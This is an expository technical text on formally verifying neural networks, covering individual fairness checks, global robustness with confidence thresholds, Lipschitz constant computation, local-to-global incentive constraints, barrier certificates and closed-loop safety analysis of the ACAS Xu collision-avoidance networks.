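*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, by Athavale and colleagues, criticises Fairify for partitioning on categorical attributes and so missing violations whose two inputs fall in different partitions. By its own description, Fairify splits any attribute whose range is too wide, categorical or not. It misses these violations only if the two inputs are allowed to differ in an attribute that it splits.

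### What Fairify found

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. They first gave each network to the solver without partitioning the input region or simplifying the network. Given 30 hours per network, the solver settled only one. With partitioning alone, it again settled only one. Biswas and Rajan explain that partitioning makes the region smaller but leaves the network as complex as before.

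The improvement came from simplifying the network separately in each region. Inputs vary less within a region, so interval arithmetic can show that many neurons always output 0 there, and Fairify can remove them without changing the network's output in that region. In one region of the census data, it removed 86% of the neurons and then found a violation in about 21 seconds. The violation was a pair of 89-year-olds who both worked 59 hours a week and differed only in a protected attribute.

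With this step added, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, every time by finding a counterexample. A network that is individually fair over all its inputs is also fair within each region, so a violation in one region is enough to show that the network is unfair. For one census network, Fairify tried only 10 of the 16,000 regions, finding violations in three and running out of time on the other seven. Proving that network fair would have required all 16,000 regions to pass. One credit network was unfair because of violations in two of its 201 regions, although the other 199 passed.

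Biswas and Rajan then reran Fairify on the remaining six networks with smaller regions and twice the time. It found counterexamples for three and could not decide whether the other three were fair, so it had not proved any of the 25 networks fair.

A counterexample shows that the network is unfair somewhere in the input domain, but not that the unfairness affects any real person. The domain contains every combination of attribute values within the given ranges, including unlikely ones such as an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. Users can restrict the check to a narrower group, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education.

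If the solver still hasn't reached an answer, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unimportant. This can change the network's behaviour, so a proof then applies only to the simplified network. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the simplified networks in practice, one for each region. The splicing test shows that this is safe, because any two people who must receive the same decision fall into the same region and so go through the same network.

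### Measuring how much of the domain is fair

A network may treat almost everyone in a region fairly even if the region contains a counterexample. Kim and colleagues therefore designed FairQuant to measure how much of the domain is fair. It splits regions only where necessary, and in each region it computes bounds on the network's score for each of two groups, such as men and women. The network accepts a person if the score is positive and rejects them if it is negative.

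- If both groups always score above zero, or both always below, the region is fair.
- If one group always scores above zero and the other always below, every pair in the region is treated unequally.
- Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region along the attribute that appears to influence the score most.

As in the login example, this replaces a comparison of pairs with checks on single inputs. "Everyone in this region is accepted" is a stronger condition than fairness requires, but small regions often meet it. A region that contains both accepted and rejected people cannot, so FairQuant has to keep splitting such regions.

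Kim and colleagues illustrate FairQuant with a small hiring network. Applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5, a sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. FairQuant cannot decide the whole domain at once. After a split, it proves that the network treats all applicants with a score of 4 or 5 fairly, which covers 12 of the 30 pairs. Another split adds the six pairs with a score of 3. Calculating the decisions for the remaining 12 pairs by hand shows that the network treats six of them unequally. For example, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, it accepts a woman and rejects a man.

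Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from Fairify, and found counterexamples in every one. On the 25, FairQuant proved between 19% and 99.8% of the domain fair, and it never took more than about eight minutes. The other seven had up to 10,000 neurons and used COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants will reoffend. FairQuant settled the whole domain for all seven, and at least 97% of it was fair.

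Counting the regions that contain a counterexample can make a network look almost entirely unfair even when most of its input domain is fair. When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on one credit network, it found a counterexample in 194 of 201 regions, but FairQuant proved that at least 58% of the same domain was fair.

These percentages weight every combination of attributes equally, so they are not the share of a bank's actual customers who are treated fairly. Kim and colleagues say the method could easily use a realistic population distribution instead.

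### Training networks to be fair

Since every trained network in these tests failed or remained undecided, Zhang and Sun (*Correct-By-Construction*, 2025) tried to build fairness in from the start. They began with six untrained networks whose weights were close to zero, one for each dataset. Fairify proved all six fair. It took 38 minutes to check all 16,000 regions of the census data, whereas it had tried only 21 regions in an hour on one trained census network.

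Zhang and Sun then trained the networks in a way meant to preserve fairness. During training, their program sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value at random. It sets the replacement probability so that the attribute's effects on the weights should cancel out on average.

To test the results, they changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data and checked whether the decision changed. It never did, for any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, the share of people whose decision stayed the same ranged from 25.6% to 96.8%. Accuracy fell slightly on the census data, from 83.3% to 83.2%, and more on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%.

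Zhang and Sun's theorem shows only that an update is expected to preserve fairness, on average over the random replacements, and its proof uses a linear approximation of each update's effect. This does not support their conclusion that the trained networks are proven fair and need no further verification. The actual updates could leave the networks slightly dependent on the protected attribute, which would matter for people close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. The test data cannot rule this out because they are only a sample. Running Fairify or FairQuant on the trained networks would provide much better evidence.

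A network that never receives the protected attribute trivially satisfies individual fairness, because it cannot give different answers to two people who differ only in that attribute. Boetius and Leue consider this kind of fairness overly simplistic for that reason. A proof of individual fairness rules out the direct use of a protected attribute, but not its indirect use through other attributes. For example, a lender that doesn't ask about race may still use postcodes, which can reveal much of the same information.

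### Why global robustness needs a different definition

A network is *locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same class to every input within distance ε of x. On a domain without gaps, a network can be locally robust at every input only if it gives every input the same class, so this condition is too strict to serve as a definition of *global robustness*.

Suppose a network classifies one picture as a cat and another as a dog. We can change the first picture into the second gradually, in steps smaller than ε. The class must change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step are less than ε apart but have different classes. So the network is not globally robust, however small ε is.

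*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that any network that distinguishes between classes has inputs at which it is not locally robust. Successful checks at selected inputs therefore cannot establish global robustness under this definition.

Fairify's relaxed definition of fairness has a similar problem. If similar people may differ in age by five years, a 30-year-old woman must get the same decision as a 35-year-old man. He must get the same decision as a 35-year-old woman, who must get the same decision as a 40-year-old man, and so on. The network therefore cannot use age at all. Biswas and Rajan tried two sets of relaxed requirements on 25 networks. They found counterexamples for 21 networks under the first set and 22 under the second, and could not settle the rest. These counterexamples do not necessarily show discrimination, because a network can fail just by using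 an attribute that the relaxed definition allows to differ.

One way to repair global robustness is to give the network an extra answer, "no reliable prediction". Two nearby inputs must then receive the same class unless at least one of them gets the extra answer. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that this definition cannot be used to verify existing classifiers without that answer. But we can convert any classifier by adding a test that returns its usual class where that class is provably stable and "no reliable prediction" everywhere else.

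The guarantee then depends on the code for this test being correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier implementations could certify answers that were not robust, and that attackers could exploit this. Some of these implementations relied on numerical approximations that do not guarantee a correct result. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved it correct.

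### Ignoring low-confidence answers

Athavale and colleagues fix the definition without adding another possible answer. They set a threshold κ on the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. If the network classifies x with confidence above κ, it must give the same class to every input within ε of x. The network may still change its answer near the boundary between two classes, as long as its confidence there is at most κ.

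Suppose a network has one input x and assigns probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to "yes". It answers "yes" when x is positive and "no" when x is negative. Let ε = 1. Only inputs between −1 and 1 are close enough to the boundary for a change of 1 to reverse the answer, and the confidence at x = 1 is about 0.73. The network is therefore robust for a threshold of 0.74 but not for 0.70. If it switched from "no" to "yes" ten times as steeply, the threshold would have to be about 0.99995. (A Lipschitz bound limits this steepness directly.)

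The new definition still compares pairs, so Athavale and colleagues use self-composition and give the combined network to the verifier Marabou. Marabou cannot handle the exact formula for confidence, so they approximate it with straight segments. The resulting error is negligible for networks with two outputs but can reach about 0.17 with three. Because the error grows with the number of outputs, the method is limited to networks with about two to five outputs.

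The tests covered four networks with up to 50 neurons each. The German credit network was globally robust above a confidence of 0.75, and the search for this threshold took 45 seconds. The COMPAS network was proved individually fair with respect to ethnicity only at a threshold of 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours. A violation occurred at a confidence of 0.969, and the method could not decide the cases between 0.969 and 0.999 because of its approximation.

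The other three networks passed the robustness check at all thresholds above 0.5. This is a surprisingly strong result for the two networks with only two outputs. The more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes only inputs very close to the decision boundary. A network that passes at 0.5 can't change its answer anywhere within a continuous range of inputs. This may mean that these small networks give nearly everyone the same answer, rather than making useful distinctions robustly.

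A network can also pass trivially because its confidence is always low, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network with two outputs computes its probabilities from a set of scores. If we divide all the scores by 1,000, every classification stays the same, but the confidence moves close to 0.5. The network then passes at a threshold of 0.75 unless the original scores were very large, although its answers are no more robust than before. Such a robustness result is therefore informative only if we also know how many real inputs exceed the threshold and whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

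### Accepting a small share of failures

If some inputs near a boundary must fail, we can also ask how common they are. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample inputs, check local robustness at each one, and show how large the sample must be to support a probabilistic guarantee about the whole network. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions, the number of classes, or how the network was trained.

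A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a network is not locally robust at 1% or more of the inputs it will receive. The chance that 459 independently chosen inputs all pass is then at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. If all 459 pass, we can be fairly confident that less than 1% of inputs fail. The calculation is the same whether each input has five numbers or 150,000.

Each local check covers all the small changes to one sampled input, and can still be difficult to carry out for a large network. But the number of checks stays manageable, and Blohm and colleagues report that their method scales to networks too large for traditional verification of the whole domain.

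The guarantee holds only for new inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and 1% of them may still fail. An attacker who can choose the starting picture, and not only alter it slightly, can search for inputs that fail.

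## When agreement between neighbouring inputs extends to the whole domain

If a requirement relates every input to every other, any division into several regions separates some related pairs. For some of these requirements, checking each region is still enough, because whenever two inputs in different regions violate the requirement, so do two inputs within a single region.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income, and the bank wants any two scores to differ by at most 2 points for every $1,000 between the incomes. One tester checks all pairs of incomes from $0 to $50,000, another checks all pairs from $50,000 to $100,000, and both find that the model passes. Neither compared an applicant who earns $40,000 with one who earns $70,000, but their results already limit the difference between those two scores. The score changes by at most 20 points between $40,000 and $50,000, and by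 at most 40 between $50,000 and $70,000. The two scores therefore differ by at most 60 points, which is the limit the bank set for a difference of $30,000.

### Lipschitz bounds

The bank's requirement is a *Lipschitz bound*. A function f has the Lipschitz bound L if, for every two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|,

where |x − y| is the distance between x and y. The smallest L that works is the function's *Lipschitz constant*.

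The bank's argument also works for inputs with many attributes. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and *closed* if it includes its own border. Suppose f is a continuous function on a convex domain, finitely many closed convex regions cover the domain, and f has the bound L on each region. Then f has the bound L everywhere:

1. Take any two inputs x and y. The domain is convex, so it contains the segment between them.
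2. Each region meets this segment in one unbroken piece, which includes its end points, or not at all. Mark x, y and the ends of all the pieces, and call the marks p₀ = x, p₁, …, pₘ = y in order.
3. Take two neighbouring marks and a point between them. Some region contains that point. Its piece of the segment cannot end between the marks, so it contains both of them.
4. The output therefore changes by at most L × |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| from each mark to the next. The marks lie in order on a straight line, so these distances add up to exactly |x − y|, and the total change is at most L × |x − y|.

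A Lipschitz bound on each of finitely many closed regions already guarantees continuity, so the proof does not assume it separately. The assumption matters when a checker leaves out the borders, because a continuous function that has the bound L inside a region also has it on the region's border.

### Jumps, detours and infinitely many regions

Suppose the score is 500 for incomes below $50,000 and 600 for incomes of $50,000 or more. If the first tester checks only incomes strictly below $50,000, the score is constant in both regions, yet a one-dollar difference in income can change it by 100 points. A Lipschitz bound therefore fails the splicing test over this partition, because two constant functions can be spliced into a step. If the first region includes $50,000, the tester finds the jump. The regions only need to share a border, whereas the check for inputs "within ε" needed an overlap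 of width ε.

No finite L works for class labels, because if we write "dog" as 0 and "cat" as 1, the label changes by 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. But the scores that determine the label can have a bound. If the cat score exceeds the dog score by 2 and the difference between them has the bound L = 4, the label stays the same for every input less than 0.5 away. A classifier can use this calculation to decide when to answer "no reliable prediction".

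In a convex domain, the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain. Without convexity, a bound on how fast the output changes can hold in every region but fail across the whole domain. Suppose the inputs are positions in a thin U-shaped corridor with two 10-metre arms 1 metre apart, and the output is the walking distance from the tip of the left arm. If we divide the corridor into the left arm, the bottom and the right arm, the output changes by at most 1 metre per metre of distance within each part. But between the two tips, which are 1 metre apart in a straight line, the output changes by 21 metres.

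*Metric Geometry of Finite Subset Spaces* (2020) gives a general rule for such domains. If we can connect any two points by a path in the domain at most λ times as long as the straight line between them, then a bound of L on each of finitely many closed regions implies a bound of λL on the whole domain. In the corridor λ is 21, so the bound is 21L, and the output reaches it.

Sometimes no finite λ exists. In *Exception sets of intrinsic and piecewise Lipschitz functions*, Leobacher and Steinicke (2021) consider a plane with a slit along the negative half of the horizontal axis. Their function multiplies a point's distance from the origin by its angle, measured from −π to π. Two points at distance r from the origin, one just above the slit and one just below it, have values close to πr and −πr, however close together they are. The function still has a Lipschitz bound if we measure distance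 along paths that go round the slit. This may be the more sensible distance for a robot that has to walk round a wall.

The number of regions also matters. If every income is its own region, any scoring model passes, because no region contains two incomes to compare. *Lusin-type theorems for Cheeger derivatives on metric measure spaces* (2015) mentions a less obvious example, the Cantor staircase. This continuous function rises from 0 to 1 although it is constant on infinitely many intervals whose lengths add up to 1. If each of these intervals is a region and every remaining point is its own region, the function passes with the bound 0.

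### Monotonicity

*Monotonicity* requires, for example, that a higher income never lower an applicant's score, all else being equal. If this holds from $0 to $50,000 and from $50,000 to $100,000, it holds from $0 to $100,000. For example, the score at $40,000 is no higher than at $50,000, which is no higher than at $70,000.

Upward jumps are allowed here, but the regions must still share their borders. Suppose the score rises from 500 to nearly 600 below $50,000, starts again at 550 at exactly $50,000, and rises from there. A tester who leaves $50,000 out of the lower region finds nothing wrong, although a one-dollar raise can lower an applicant's score by almost 50 points.

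The domain must contain every income between the two we compare, with the other attributes unchanged. If the bank accepts only applicants who earn less than $30,000 or more than $60,000, the score could rise with income within each group and still drop from the lower group to the higher one. The domain does not have to be convex, because only income changes along the chain.

The monotonicity formula in Boetius and Leue omits the condition that all else stays the same. Taken literally, it requires the model to give two applicants with equal incomes the same score, whatever their debts, because each earns at least as much as the other.

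### Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

A ReLU network is continuous, and it is linear wherever no neuron switches between active and inactive. On each linear piece, its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, so on a convex domain the constant of the whole network is the largest of these slopes. A program can search for that largest slope with one copy of the network instead of comparing two. For monotonicity, it can check that the slope with respect to income is never negative.

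The small network from the discussion of branch and bound outputs −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). It has two linear pieces, both with a steepest slope of √2, or about 1.41. A common shortcut bounds the Lipschitz constant by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. Here that gives 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, twice the true constant, because the two neurons are never active together.

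Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest slope even for functions with corners. They state this for any open domain, but their proof requires the straight segment between any two inputs to lie inside the domain, so the domain must be convex. For example, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 0 for x between 0 and 1, and 1 for x between 2 and 3. If the domain consists of only these two intervals, every slope is 0 but the Lipschitz constant is 1. Their experimental results are not affected because they use boxes, which are convex.

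Their program, LipMIP, represents the state of each neuron as a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a standard optimisation solver to find the steepest slope. They tested it on networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to find the exact constant on a small box of inputs. Multiplying the layers' individual constants took almost no time but gave a result 213% too high. The steepest slope found at randomly chosen points, which is only a lower bound, was 42% too low.

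Jordan and Dimakis also show that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximate solution to the problem for every network.

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound. In each region, the program finds the neurons that might switch. It treats each of these undecided neurons as able to pass on anything from none to all of its input, which gives an upper bound on the network's slope in that region. The program then splits the region with the highest bound along the boundary where one undecided neuron switches. Once the region with the highest bound has no undecided neurons, its bound is the network's exact maximum slope. Stopping earlier still gives a valid upper bound.

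Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends this method to other networks made of linear pieces. On three ReLU networks, it gave these constants over all possible inputs:

| Training data | Hidden neurons | Layers multiplied | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 32 | 14.27 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality | 24 | 5.86 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing | 44 | 30,848 | 10,802 | 11 hours |

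On a wine network with 48 hidden neurons, the program had not finished after 12 hours. Restricting the inputs can make the computation much faster. For a network of the same size with a different activation function, computing the constant over all inputs took about six minutes and gave 4.23. With every input between −0.1 and 0.1, it took five seconds and gave 3.32.

Exact values also expose errors in faster methods. LipSDP, a widely used method for computing upper bounds, returned 5,895 for the bike-sharing network, little more than half the true constant. Anyone who used that figure to certify predictions could have declared unstable ones safe. Upper bounds are still the practical choice for larger networks, and newer methods such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tighten them by using the limits of the input region at every layer.

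### Small lies and large lies

Economists face a similar problem when they design auctions and voting rules. A *mechanism* asks people for their preferences and chooses an outcome, possibly by lottery. It is *truthful* if nobody can do better by reporting false preferences. Checking this directly would require comparing every possible set of true preferences with every possible lie. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, asks when it is enough to rule out small lies.

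Let u list the values a person places on the outcomes, and let f(u) list the probabilities the mechanism assigns to those outcomes when the person reports u. If the person reports v instead, their expected value is u·f(v), the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Truthfulness requires u·f(u) ≥ u·f(v) for all u and v.

Carroll proves that if the set of possible preferences is convex and no one can gain from a small lie, then no one can gain from any lie. The condition on small lies is that each u has a neighbourhood such that, for every u′ in it, a person with preferences u does not gain by reporting u′, nor does a person with preferences u′ gain by reporting u.

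As with Lipschitz bounds, the proof divides the segment between u and v into short steps. The difficulty is that each step compares outcomes by the values of someone on the segment, not by those of the person at u. One intermediate point is enough to show how the proof gets round this. Let w be halfway between u and v, and suppose that nobody gains by a lie between u and w or between w and v, in either direction. Since u = 2w − v,

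u·(f(w) − f(v)) = 2 × w·(f(w) − f(v)) + v·(f(v) − f(w)).

Neither term on the right is negative, because the person at w does not gain by reporting v and the person at v does not gain by reporting w. So the person at u likes f(w) at least as much as f(v). That person also likes f(u) at least as much as f(w), and therefore does not gain by reporting v. With more intermediate points, only the weights in the proof change.

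The proof requires checking both that no person gains from a small lie and that no one with nearly the same preferences gains by imitating that person. Carroll describes a mechanism that gives everyone whichever of two outcomes they like less, and gives indifferent people the second outcome. Anyone with a definite preference gets the same outcome after a sufficiently small lie, and indifferent people have nothing to gain from lying, so the first check finds no problem. But people who slightly prefer the second outcome can get it by claiming to be indifferent, which the second check detects.

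Carroll shows that the theorem can fail without convexity, as it does for *single-peaked* preferences, where people have a favourite point on a scale and like options less the further they lie from it. Suppose a town chooses between low, medium and high spending. One resident values these at 10, 2 and 0, and another at 0, 2 and 10. Both would rather toss a coin between low and high, worth 5 on average, than have medium spending, worth 2.

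Suppose the mechanism tosses the coin for people who prefer the toss to medium spending and also prefer low spending to medium, and gives everyone else medium spending. The second resident gains by pretending to be the first, but no small lie helps. The halfway point between the two residents' preferences is 5, 2 and 5, which is not single-peaked. Any gradual route between them that stays single-peaked passes through preferences that do not favour the coin toss over medium spending.

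Convexity is not necessary, however. If residents report only a ranking of the options, Carroll proves that ruling out lies that swap two neighbouring options rules out all lies, even when preferences are single-peaked. *Local incentive compatibility in non-convex type-spaces* (Kumar and Roy, 2021) gives a condition that covers other non-convex cases.

Wherever the theorem applies, a mechanism that is truthful against small lies is truthful against all lies. Detecting and punishing large lies therefore doesn't let a designer use any mechanism that wasn't already truthful.

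### When chains lose strength

If a Lipschitz bound, monotonicity or truthfulness holds between all neighbouring inputs in a convex set, it holds equally strongly between distant inputs. The requirement that nearby inputs get the same label also extends in full, but on a connected domain it forces every input to get the same label.

When a property allows some tolerance, it can hold in every region but not over the whole domain. Suppose the bank lets the score fall by up to 1 point as income rises, and checks ten income bands separately. Every band can pass while the score falls by 10 points from the lowest income to the highest. To guarantee a total fall of at most 1 point, the bank could limit the fall in each band to 0.1 points, but this would reject some models that meet the overall limit.

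*Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) finds a similar loss for a weaker form of truthfulness, measured by a number r up to 1, where 1 means full truthfulness. A mechanism that achieves r against small lies is guaranteed to achieve r² against all lies. Nothing is lost at r = 1, but a mechanism that achieves 0.9 against small lies is guaranteed only 0.81 against all lies.

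## Safety over many steps

A chain can also be a sequence of steps in time. Software that steers a car or an aircraft chooses an action based on the current situation, and that action leads to the next situation, where the software must choose again. We call the situation a *state* and the rule that picks an action in every state a *policy*. A typical safety requirement is that the system stay out of unsafe states for T steps, or forever.

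Whether "stay safe for T steps" is local depends on which states the checker partitions. If the policy and its surroundings contain no randomness, each starting state leads to one run, which is either safe or not. The requirement is then a single-input property, and it is local over any partition of the starting states. Checking even one starting state, though, means following the system through all T steps. It would be easier to partition the states in which the policy chooses its actions and judge each choice where it occurs, but the requirement is not local over that kind of partition.

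### An obstacle with two ways round it

Suppose a vehicle starts at lateral position 0, and an obstacle two steps ahead covers positions −1 to 1. At each step the vehicle moves one unit forward and one unit to the left or right. A policy that always moves left passes the obstacle at −2, and a policy that always moves right passes it at 2.

A policy that uses the left policy for the first step and the right policy for the second moves the vehicle to −1, then back to 0, where it hits the obstacle. This splice of two safe policies is unsafe, so no set of pass-or-fail checks on separate states can determine whether a policy is safe. The same problem occurs if the states are divided by position instead of time. A policy that moves right whenever the vehicle is left of centre, and left otherwise, also splices the two safe policies and steers into the obstacle.

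The vehicle can face a choice only at the start and, one step later, at −1 or 1. It can move left or right in each of these three states, so there are eight policies, of which four are safe. In each state, some safe policy moves left and another moves right. Any state-by-state checks that accept all four safe policies must therefore also accept the four unsafe ones.

### Fixing an invariant first

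We can get a state-by-state check back if we first decide where the vehicle may go:

1. Choose a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state.
2. For each state in the set, check that the policy's action leads to another state in the set.

If every state passes, the set is an invariant. The run starts inside it and no step leaves it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Once we fix the set, whether an action is acceptable depends only on the state in which the policy takes it. The second step therefore checks a single-input property of the policy, so we can divide the work however we like.

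In the obstacle example there are three useful sets, each of which also contains the states beyond the obstacle on its route:

| Routes in the set | What the policy must do | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | Move left at the start and at −1 | 2 |
| Right only | Move right at the start and at 1 | 2 |
| Both | Move left at −1 and right at 1 | 2 |

Together, these checks accept all four safe policies and no unsafe one. The same is true in general. If a system is safe forever, the states it can reach form an invariant, so it passes the check for that set. Long-run safety is therefore a union of local properties, one for each invariant. Such a union need not be local, as the splice showed. A proof of safety has to specify the invariant, because that determines which checks apply.

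A safe policy can fail the check because the checker chose the wrong invariant. The policy that always moves left is safe, but it fails the check for both routes because it would hit the obstacle from position 1, which it never visits.

The set of all states that are not yet unsafe is rarely an invariant. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 30 metres per second has not crashed, but no action can prevent a crash. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to avoid one. A suitable invariant must leave out every state in which the gap is too short for the closing speed.

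No general method can always determine whether a suitable invariant exists. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network in a loop, whether it will ever reach a given set of states. This holds even when the network has only three inputs and the loop merely feeds its output back as the next input. Their proof builds a network that performs one step of a simple computer program, so running the network in a loop runs the program. An algorithm that could decide whether the loop reaches given states could therefore also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. For a single pass through the network, the corresponding question is NP-complete, so an algorithm can always answer it, though it may take very long. If someone proposes an invariant that linear inequalities can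 describe, checking it for this simple loop only requires answering questions about single passes.

### Barrier functions

For systems that move continuously, engineers often describe the invariant with a *barrier function*, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

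- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B fall.

B would have to rise through zero on any run from a starting state to an unsafe one, and the last condition rules that out. The states where B is at most zero therefore form an invariant. Each condition concerns one state at a time, so the checker doesn't have to compute any runs. A system that moves in discrete steps could jump over the states where B is zero, so for such a system the checker has to examine every state where B is at most zero, not only those where it is zero.

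*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states are those within 1 of the point (2, 2). Apart from its sign, the barrier is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. All the starting states lie inside this circle, and the nearest unsafe state is about 1.83 from the origin. The remaining condition is that the motion points inward everywhere on the circle. The only suitable automatic solver timed out on this condition, whose formula contains a cosine. A language model then wrote a proof that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the proof checker Lean accepted its third attempt.

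A separate program can check a barrier's conditions however the barrier was found, so it is reasonable to let neural networks and language models propose barriers. The usual method is to train a small neural network on sampled states to act as B. A verifier then searches for a state that violates a condition, and any such state goes into the next round of training.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two stages. During training, their program bounds B over whole regions and penalises every bound that allows a violation. Once the penalty reaches zero, the bounds prove that no violation exists in those regions. The method succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems, which had up to nine state variables. On a system with eight variables, it took about 1 second. FOSSIL, which alternates between training and verification, took 48 seconds on the same system and failed in two of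 its ten attempts. On one system with two variables, however, the new method took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies barriers after training with a form of branch and bound. The program divides the state space into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. If it cannot decide whether the barrier conditions hold on a piece, it splits that piece along its longest edge. Verifying one barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.66 seconds and 1,432 regions, compared with 635 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Most of the splitting happened where the conditions only just held.

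These are *control* barrier functions, which require only that some available action keep the system inside the invariant, so a policy might still choose a different action. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the barrier together with a specific policy.

Their language model proposed proofs of safety or stability for 105 systems, and the checkers accepted 81 of them. When the model had only one attempt and no feedback, they accepted about 63. For 22 of the 81, automatic solvers alone did not finish the proof. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a language model specifically to propose barriers. Searching for a barrier and its proof together is a hard optimisation problem, but once the barrier is fixed, the remaining problem is convex and easy to solve. They report that this approach is several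 orders of magnitude faster than older numerical methods.

All these proofs assume that the equations describing the system's motion are correct. If a real aircraft turns more slowly than the equations predict, it may leave the invariant even though every check passed.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

The properties that verifiers check on the ACAS Xu networks restrict only single advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". To learn whether the networks prevent collisions, we have to study them in a *closed loop*, where each advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the networks' next input.

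Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the full set of 45 networks. They assumed ideal conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. A collision here means the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

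Their program works backwards from the collisions. It divides all collision states into about 1.27 million regions and computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then goes back another second. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from an ordinary start to a collision. If it runs out of earlier states, no such path leads to that region. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds each state to a grid before passing it to a network, so its proofs apply to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions without rounding to see whether they still occurred.

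The program usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

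Random simulation would have found few of these cases. On average, there were about 17 collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and about seven in 150 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. The problem may be negligible for typical traffic, but the system is there to handle rare encounters, and it caused at least one of these collisions itself.

Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding is safe for a narrower range of speeds, when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

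### Why regional bounds loosen with time

Julian and Kochenderfer work forwards instead. They built two smaller systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS family, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and divided the states of each into *cells*. Their program proceeds as follows:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
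3. Compute where the aircraft could be one second later under each of those advisories, and mark every cell that this area touches.
4. Repeat until the program marks a collision cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without containing a collision, it is an invariant, and the proof holds for all future time. This happened for both systems. The proof for HorizontalCAS took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and it guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet.

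The marked area tends to grow faster than the area the aircraft can reach. Suppose an object starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre and drifts 0.5 metres to the right every second, and we follow it with cells 1 metre wide. After one second it lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which touches two cells, so we mark everything from 0 to 2. An object starting anywhere in that marked area would be between 0.5 and 2.5 a second later, so we then mark 0 to 3. After ten seconds we have marked 0 to 11, although the object must be between 5 and 6.

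Every regional bound in this calculation is correct. The error arises because we forget at each step where in the cell the object can be. With cells 10 centimetres wide, the bound would be off by at most 1 metre at either end. But that takes ten times as many cells, or a thousand times as many for a system with three state variables.

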